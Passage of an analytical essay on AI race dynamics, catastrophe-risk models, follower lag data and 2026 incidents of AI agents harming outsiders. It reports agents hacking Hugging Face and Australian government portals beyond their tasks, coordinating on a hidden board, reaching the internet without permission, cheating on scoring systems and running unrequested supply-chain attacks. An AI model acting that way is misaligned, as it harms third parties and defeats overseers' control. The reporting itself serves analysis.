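| 0 (state hazard only) | 1% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.35 | 70% |
| 1 | 2% | 0.50 | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.00 | 37% |

When ζ is 1, each invention is like pulling the trigger in Russian roulette, and doing it sooner doesn't change the overall risk. When ζ is above 1, running two risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn, so acceleration raises the risk. If the only hazard comes from taking steps, stopping for good is safest because the most dangerous steps never happen.

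Safety measures can also progress with time rather than with technology. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is the technology level multiplied by a factor that falls as (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>. If technology grows as (1 + t)<sup>0.5</sup>, the cumulative hazard is 2 and civilization has about a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, catastrophe is certain. A frontier lab is closer to this example than to the basic model if it speeds up capabilities while legislators and safety researchers work at their usual pace. The favourable result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together.

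Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect safety to keep up with technology. In their main model, a planner chooses what fraction x of potential consumption people enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is proportional to A<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>, where A is the level of technology. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so giving up a tenth of consumption cuts the hazard by 19 percent. While society is poor, the planner gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. As society grows richer, it has less use for another dollar of consumption and more to lose in a catastrophe, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. In the model, survival is possible under this policy only if the value of extra consumption falls faster than 1/C as consumption C grows.

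The simulation starts in 1949 and puts today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard begins to fall about 25 years from now, but its long-run rate of decline, by the model's formula, is only 0.4 percent a year, so the dangerous period lasts for centuries. The chance of survival from today is about 65 percent, and advancing all technology by ten years would raise that by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a lab that advanced all technology by one month would raise it by about 0.005 points, and an extra step hazard of 0.008 percent would cancel that gain. The model supports steady economic growth much better than it supports a hurried release.

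A wise planner may also be hard to find. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, one reader objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered. AI labs that fear losing to one another are in a similar position. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reduce or overturn their result, and say that this result is no argument against regulating risky technology. According to a *Summary* of his work, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model attributed the risk to consumption, although technology is the more likely source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the 2024 model answers this objection because it makes technology a direct source of hazard.

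In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that slowing down usually makes a civilizational failure more likely. But catastrophe is certain in the model when growth stops forever at a dangerous level, and a temporary pause need not make it certain. In a passage that 2PM quotes from the same version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also write that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments.

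*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a case in which transformative AI does not reduce existential risk and faster growth increases it. A planner with relative risk aversion well above 1 would essentially never choose to have such AI. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same parameter must be above 1 for anyone to survive in the long run. People who would pay a great deal for safety once they are rich also gain little from becoming much richer, so they have little reason to risk their lives for more wealth.

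### Benefits for people now alive

Growth in consumption may be the smaller part of what AI could offer. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and argues that superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging. He considers only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and would have 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If launching superintelligence now carries a probability p of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as

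(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research continues, people can also launch later. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining danger. Waiting a year raises the chance of a good launch from 80 to 82 percent, but only 97.5 percent of people live to see it, so on average they gain nothing. If the danger started at 50 percent, they should wait about nine years, until it had fallen to roughly 20 percent. Across Bostrom's cases, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly,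 because fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough, while very slow progress reduces the danger too little to justify the deaths during the wait.

The simple model's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the deaths come late in that period. With the lower rate, waiting a year in the 20 percent example would raise the average person's chance of living to see a good launch from 80 to about 81.4 percent. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, but a planner who used real mortality figures would still wait longer than the simple model recommends.

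Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after the first AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. In many of his cases, it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This argument supports fast research much better than fast release, and it only works if someone is able to pause.

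The relevant benefit of a single lab's advance is the time it saves. If it brings a successful superintelligence forward by a month, and superintelligence immediately ends all deaths, the advance saves about 5 million lives, mostly of people who own no part of the lab. Counting only people alive today, an added extinction risk of 0.065 percentage points would cause as many expected deaths, so the advance saves lives on balance only if it adds less risk than that. An advance that speeds up chatbot development by a month also may not bring a cure for aging a month closer.

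It also matters that Bostrom's new arithmetic omits future people. He argued earlier that they are so numerous that even a tiny cut in extinction risk outweighs billions of lives saved by faster progress. A reader who accepts that argument can agree with all of the new arithmetic and still want to wait. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the older argument and defends faster AI for the sake of people alive today.

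The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can refuse the operation, and Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom concedes that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, and proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculation matches what people want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Many care about their grandchildren or about humanity's survival, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out.

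Waiting also imposes deaths on people who did not agree to them. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, and someone with a year to live might accept a gamble that a healthy student would reject. This is a good argument against treating delay as neutral, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for both of them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival would take larger risks. A lab that cites the benefits to other people would be more convincing if it let those people decide how much risk is acceptable.

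### A lead as room to slow down

A developer two years ahead of its rivals could pause for a year of testing, which it could hardly do if they were close behind. People who trust the leader more than its rivals therefore want it to stay ahead. This argument is most often made about states. According to the newsletter post *AI acceleration*, Aschenbrenner fears authoritarian control if China gets superintelligence first. The post compares this to Ord's "world in chains", a global regime whose surveillance makes resistance impossible. Such a regime would be an existential catastrophe if it could never fall.

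The size of the lead needed depends on what the leader would do with the time. In Bostrom's account, the most productive safety work takes weeks to months after AGI arrives, and fast progress then continues for about a year. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up with American labs suggests that the United States would have time for most of this work. But if two American companies are a month apart, neither can pause for a year without losing to the other, so using the lead over China would require a domestic rule that binds both. Thieves could also end the lead immediately by copying the model's weights.

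The leader would also have to know when to stop and be willing to do it. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe still passes a given test four times out of five. The leader's managers would have to hold back a product that had passed most of its tests, while investors waited for returns and rivals caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader holds back only under certain conditions, including the right expectations about the follower. A company could make a promise to stop more believable by giving outsiders the power to block a release, because its managers might otherwise change their minds.

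A leader that pauses needs to use the time to do something with lasting effect, since the follower will reach the same capability soon after the pause. It could share its safety methods or use its own system to build defences against a less careful one. Sharing can backfire if it tempts the follower to launch sooner, as in the race that Stafford and colleagues modelled.

Building a lead can shorten the time before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose a lab hurries to get six months ahead and its rivals speed up in response, bringing the first dangerous system four months sooner. If the leader then pauses for the full six months, deployment comes two months later than if it had never hurried, and safety researchers get six months with the real system. If it pauses for only one month, deployment comes three months earlier than if it had never hurried.

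## Data on how fast followers catch up and how rivals respond

A leader that pauses keeps its lead only until its rivals catch up, which would take weeks or months by recent estimates. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

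### Turning months into index points

Epoch AI uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how far followers lag behind the frontier. Raw test scores are hard to compare because developers report results on different tests, and a test stops being useful once every new model passes it. The index combines results from more than 50 tests into one number for each model. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from developers and test creators. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and the first GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. The index measures general ability on tests, so a model with a higher score isn't necessarily more dangerous.

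According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a four-month lag should produce a gap of 4.7 points, but the average gap between January and May 2026 was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress. Much of the mismatch comes from Epoch AI's lenient standard for deciding that an open model has caught up. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled test results. It counts an older frontier model as matched if the open model beats it in at least 5 percent of those runs. If the open model must instead have the higher central estimate, the lag grows to six months, or 7 points at the usual rate.

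Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Based on central estimates, Kimi K2.6 was therefore a little over six months behind the frontier at the end of May.

Even six months may understate the lag. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and that the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. Release dates also distort the comparison. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that outsiders see progress only when a lab launches something, so a developer looks further behind the day before a launch than the day after. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's releases and compare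 the lines.

Many followers keep their weights private, and some are much closer to the top. The table uses scores from the June 2026 edition of the index and converts each gap into months at 14 points a year. Scores shift slightly between editions as the institute adds tests.

| Developer and model | Released in 2026 | Score | Points behind the top | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
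| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 16 June | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek, V4-Pro (open weights) | 24 April | 149.7 | 11.6 | 9.9 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 12.4 | 10.6 |

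Anthropic released a model that scored within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days after OpenAI released it, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. If OpenAI had never built GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's work had continued unchanged, the public would have had a model of nearly the same ability about seven weeks later, so OpenAI's restraint would have gained little time. It would have gained more if Anthropic in fact learned from OpenAI's models or sped up its work because of them.

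Epoch AI reports that Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Both figures may be right, because a gap of 2.7 percent could take a month or a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising.

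### The lag in hacking

A general index is a poor guide to any one danger, so a narrower measure is more useful for judging what a follower adds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published one for cyber capabilities in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

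The shorter figure comes from 70 brief hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, including one where an attack on a company takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

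GLM-5.2 matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the institute says its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 then outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

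A model can lead on one test and still be half a year behind the frontier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent in August on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed it 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on a version of the index for cyber skills.

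GLM-5.3 was half a year behind but could still do harm. Programmers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Follower models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimates that a long run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could try V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, although V4-Pro got less far on average. AISI adds that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of the open models, and that when V4-Pro refused a task, the testers just asked again.

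### How long anyone stays on top

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

These figures measure how long each model led, and OpenAI often replaced its own leading model. Its o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so the company held first place for 194 days in a row. By the release dates in the institute's tables, OpenAI led again from 16 April to 18 November 2025, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro in turn. A company can lead for seven months even if a typical model leads for seven weeks, and the company's lead matters more than the model's to a lab that wants time to pause. Some new leaders were also ahead by too little to mean much, since the count treats any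 model with a higher central estimate as a new leader.

Leads can start well before the public sees them. ChinaTalk notes that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. If no rival had an equally good unreleased model by then, OpenAI led for about 18 months.

### How followers catch up

Most followers have much less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A lab with less compute can try to make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs.

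Poorer labs probably don't have an advantage in inventing new methods. Scarcity encourages them to take risks on cheaper methods, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But most compute at AI companies goes into experiments, so richer labs can test more ideas. They can also pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI.

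A successful launch makes copying easier by showing everyone that a method works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Big labs benefit from these routes too, since they read the academic literature and hire from poorer rivals. And a lab that learned a new method on launch day might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing.

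Training on another model's outputs, loosely called distillation, gives followers the clearest advantage. Epoch AI reports that researchers trained several small models on examples of reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, then scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. About 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, can be enough for this training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way. A leader could prevent followers from training on its best model's outputs by keeping that model private.

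Estimates of how much compute a follower saves vary widely. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, and it guesses that the reduction is several-fold across a broad range of skills. Epoch AI's tables also allow comparisons between whole models. DeepSeek-V3 outscored GPT-4 21 months later with about a sixth of its estimated training compute, equivalent to a nearly threefold reduction per year. DeepSeek-V3.2 outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later with about an eighth, equivalent to a reduction of about 15 times per year. Neither comparison is controlled, and the totals omit failed experiments and the compute used to build any other company's model whose outputs DeepSeek may have used.

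Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that greater efficiency lets more developers afford a given capability and lets those with the biggest budgets reach a higher one. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that cost $100 million to train then costs $33 million, so more companies can build it. A leader with $1 billion can now build what would have cost $3 billion, so it stays ahead. Wider access matters most for misuse, while the leader's more capable models probably matter more for loss of control.

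In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched frontier models within a year of their release, which widens access further. The gap between leading American and Chinese companies could still grow if American companies build data centres faster than export controls let Chinese ones buy chips, or if the leaders use their own models to speed up research. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu AI, has suggested that the gap with the United States may already be widening.

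### What rivals did after a famous launch

People who think that a leader's advance makes its rivals hurry often cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

Several rival projects began before ChatGPT, so it can't have caused them to start. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) records that the Chinese group behind the GLM models published GLM-130B, a large language model, in August 2022 and a first chat version in March 2023. Anthropic's first Claude also predated ChatGPT. ChatGPT may still have changed when these developers released their models and how much money investors offered for the next ones. Karnofsky and his reader disagreed about this effect.

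OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* dates the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, to four months later. Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Four months is a short time, but DeepSeek had just finished a strong general model, DeepSeek-V3, and built R1 on it. The release dates don't show whether DeepSeek began its reasoning work before or after OpenAI's launch, or whether the launch sped up work it had already begun.

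The frontier has also moved faster in the era of reasoning models, at 14 index points a year compared with 6 for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model. If that date is right, the release can't be the only cause of the industry's faster progress, and part of the speedup comes from the reasoning method itself, which would have worked for whoever found it first.

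DeepSeek's R1 seems to have brought in new competitors. Willison (2025) quotes an observer of Chinese AI who wrote that some labs "literally started their foundation model effort after DeepSeek", and that many needed only six months to approach the best open models. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. The American response is harder to interpret. OpenAI had announced its o3 model in December 2024, before R1, so the release of o3 the following April isn't evidence that R1 prompted a new project.

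R1's effect in China is the best evidence here that a launch can start new projects, and R1 was a follower's model. A cheap, open copy of a known method may encourage imitators more than the original does, because it shows that a company can build such a model without OpenAI's budget. This suggests that a follower can spread danger without advancing the frontier. DeepSeek's share of the blame is still hard to separate from OpenAI's, since R1 followed OpenAI's reasoning models.

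No one can observe how the industry would have developed without its leader. Better chips, published research and eager investors can make several labs speed up together, and the first launch will then look like the cause. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026, and the two models scored within 0.3 index points of each other. Neither company could have built its model in response to the other's, but if one had launched three months later, outsiders might well have called it a response. Internal records of when each lab began a project, and how its budget changed after a rival's launch, would be much better evidence than release dates.

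### The slowdowns of 2026

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint can lead its rivals to slow down, speed up or do neither, depending on the size of the prize. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

Axios reported in mid-August that Chinese labs were forging ahead while some American labs slowed their releases over security risks, citing Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3 as its example. Z.ai had released GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.1 in April and GLM-5.2 in June, so an August release fit its usual two-month schedule and doesn't show that it was taking advantage of the slowdown. Z.ai also showed some caution by initially limiting access to selected security partners.

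Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September. A few days later, Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of the labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a joint slowdown.

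OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models that month, but because of a security failure, not the agreement. One of the models had gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that on 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, and internal use of its frontier models. The 11-day pause must therefore have begun around 20 September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI later said the pause had set it back against competitors.

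That loss is too small to see in public data. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by about 0.4 points in 11 days, much less than the uncertainty in any model's score. A rival's release during those days would not show how it reacted to the pause either, because a lab needs months to train a model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. For three weeks, a rival that relied on public statements could have thought that OpenAI was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, this kind of delay in detecting a rival's moves makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

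Anthropic announced a longer slowdown on 30 November, delaying pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. Business Standard reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that no security incident prompted it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger ones. Six weeks corresponds to about 1.6 index points and is nearly as long as a typical model ranks first.

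Anthropic's delay is only partial, because smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It had raised $81.3 billion by going public on 19 November, so it could afford to wait. Its new shareholders bought in before hearing about the delay.

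OpenAI published its own proposals within hours, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Agreement on principles had come quickly in September too, yet Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) observes that eleven weeks later there were no new laws or real enforcement. In December it was too early to tell whether any rival would change its training. If OpenAI or Google slows down in early 2027, it may be following Anthropic's example, worrying about the same dangers or preparing for regulation. If one of them speeds up, it may be exploiting the delay or carrying out a plan it made in the summer.

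## Incidents in which developers' models harmed outsiders

OpenAI's pause in September followed one of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got into other people's computers. Most of these agents were being trained or tested, not working for customers, so a lab can harm outsiders before it sells them anything.

### The attack on Hugging Face

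Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its agents had carried out the breach.

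OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they needed, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than customers' versions have. Agents that were stuck on test problems searched other companies' systems for answers and shared what they found on a message board they had set up inside OpenAI's infrastructure, but the attack did not improve their scores. Of the problems discussed on the board, 93 percent were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

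IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reports that by late July, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached.

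Hugging Face had to detect the attack, contain it and work out what had happened. The attack also harmed OpenAI. The agents took over one of its research clusters, the company delayed some training, and Fortune expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect its share price when it went public. The prospect of such harm gave OpenAI a selfish reason to be careful, as in Gan's model, but not one strong enough to prevent the attack.

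Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises checking its account (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They confirmed that agents had coordinated the attack over several days. Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could cover, which ended on 13 July. This excluded most of the following week, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and late May, when an OpenAI team had noticed agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident in early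 July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

### A government portal in Australia

In mid-June, another OpenAI agent was researching Australian public spending on medicines. After a request for some of the data was refused, it got into an old portal at Services Australia, the social services agency, and copied unpublished health statistics and internal files. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that these were aggregate figures and that the government does not think the agent saw anyone's personal data.

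OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the Australian government on 10 September, nearly three months after the event, by emailing a general address for reports of security flaws. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the Australian government too.

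The government commissioned an urgent review and accepted its recommendations in November, including compulsory reporting of such incidents. It called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and an OpenAI executive apologised to a parliamentary committee. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no existing law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. The Australian public therefore presumably paid for the review and the repairs.

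This was one of at least four cases in which OpenAI's agents got into Australian government sites. In another, an agent reached a research database at the New South Wales crime statistics office, and OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. OpenAI credited the faster warning to new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model under test uses the internet unexpectedly. The harm to outsiders depends partly on how much a lab spends on such monitoring, and a lab can spend more on it without making its models less capable.

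### Anthropic's tests and a government institute's

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's systems, and four of the six involved the same organisation, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. The earliest incidents dated from April. PBS reports that the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

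Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted its cyber tests that day and identified all three incidents the next. It notified the three organisations on 27 July, but reached only two, and told the public on 30 July. Anthropic ran the tests with an outside firm, Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between them had left the test environment connected to the internet. The figures come from Anthropic's own search, and a rate of one run in about 23,500 is weak evidence of how often its models would compromise real-world systems in a test that gave them a good opportunity.

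On 28 July, Britain's AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some by GPT-5.6 Sol. It had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

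AISI has no product to rush to market, so commercial competition cannot fully explain these incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all testing for dangerous abilities, so some of the harm to outsiders came from safety work. A lab that skipped such tests would cause fewer of these incidents for a while, but it might release a more dangerous model. The complaint against the leader still partly holds, because developers have to run these tests each time they build a model with new abilities.

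### Whether stronger models did worse

AISI's simulations provide the best evidence on this question. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that many other programs rely on. The Next Web reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the targets were outside the assigned task. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

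Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but the rate depends on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. The same percentages could result if Sol had attempted as many attacks as Astra and failed at more of them. The distinction matters little to victims, since a successful attack harms them either way, but it matters for forecasting because developers might train away the willingness while the skill remained.

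OpenAI, however, says its evaluations found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that recorded 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol, although Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has no commercial reason to make Astra look safer. On those figures, Astra's violations would have to be more than twice as harmful as Sol's on average to cancel out the improvement. That is possible for a model that can carry out what it attempts, but nobody has measured the harm per violation.

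AISI also looked at cheating in its hacking tests. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of cases and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 9.1 percent, and Mythos Preview, one of the best models at hacking that AISI had tested, in 7.8 percent. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thought training methods mattered a great deal.

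A more capable model can therefore break the rules less often and still be more dangerous when it does. The results don't show that each advance makes models behave worse, but they don't show that the newer models are safe either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### Developers behind the leader

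OpenAI's spokesman said that every major AI lab had identified the same problem. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) names two others, Anthropic and Meta, that have said their systems hacked into places they should not have been, but does not mention Google. Meta's best model in June was nearly six months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, so a developer can evidently be well behind the leader and still have a model that breaks into other people's computers.

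Anthropic's cases included guessing a weak password, which takes much less ability than the attack on Hugging Face did. One of the models involved was Opus 4.7, which was no longer Anthropic's strongest by July. A trailing lab can't excuse this kind of harm by pointing to the leader's better model, because that model did not protect the organisations that the weaker one broke into. The excuse is more plausible for the most sophisticated attacks, but perhaps not for long, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, as AISI measured, they would match July's frontier between November 2026 and February 2027.

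The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* also mentions a claim by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese follower Alibaba, tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. This is much weaker evidence than a breach that the victim has confirmed, because the claim comes from a competitor and describes only an attempt inside a test.

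A follower's model also helped the defenders. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said in November that the company first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that the company then switched to an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own machines. Wolf added that the same qualities can help attackers.

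Some of these incidents also shared testers or test conditions. Irregular, which ran Anthropic's three faulty tests, has also worked with AISI on cyber evaluations. A single AISI exercise produced incidents with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. One tester's mistake can therefore appear in several developers' records, and counting each incident as independent proof that the developer is careless would overstate the evidence.

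### How many incidents nobody has heard about

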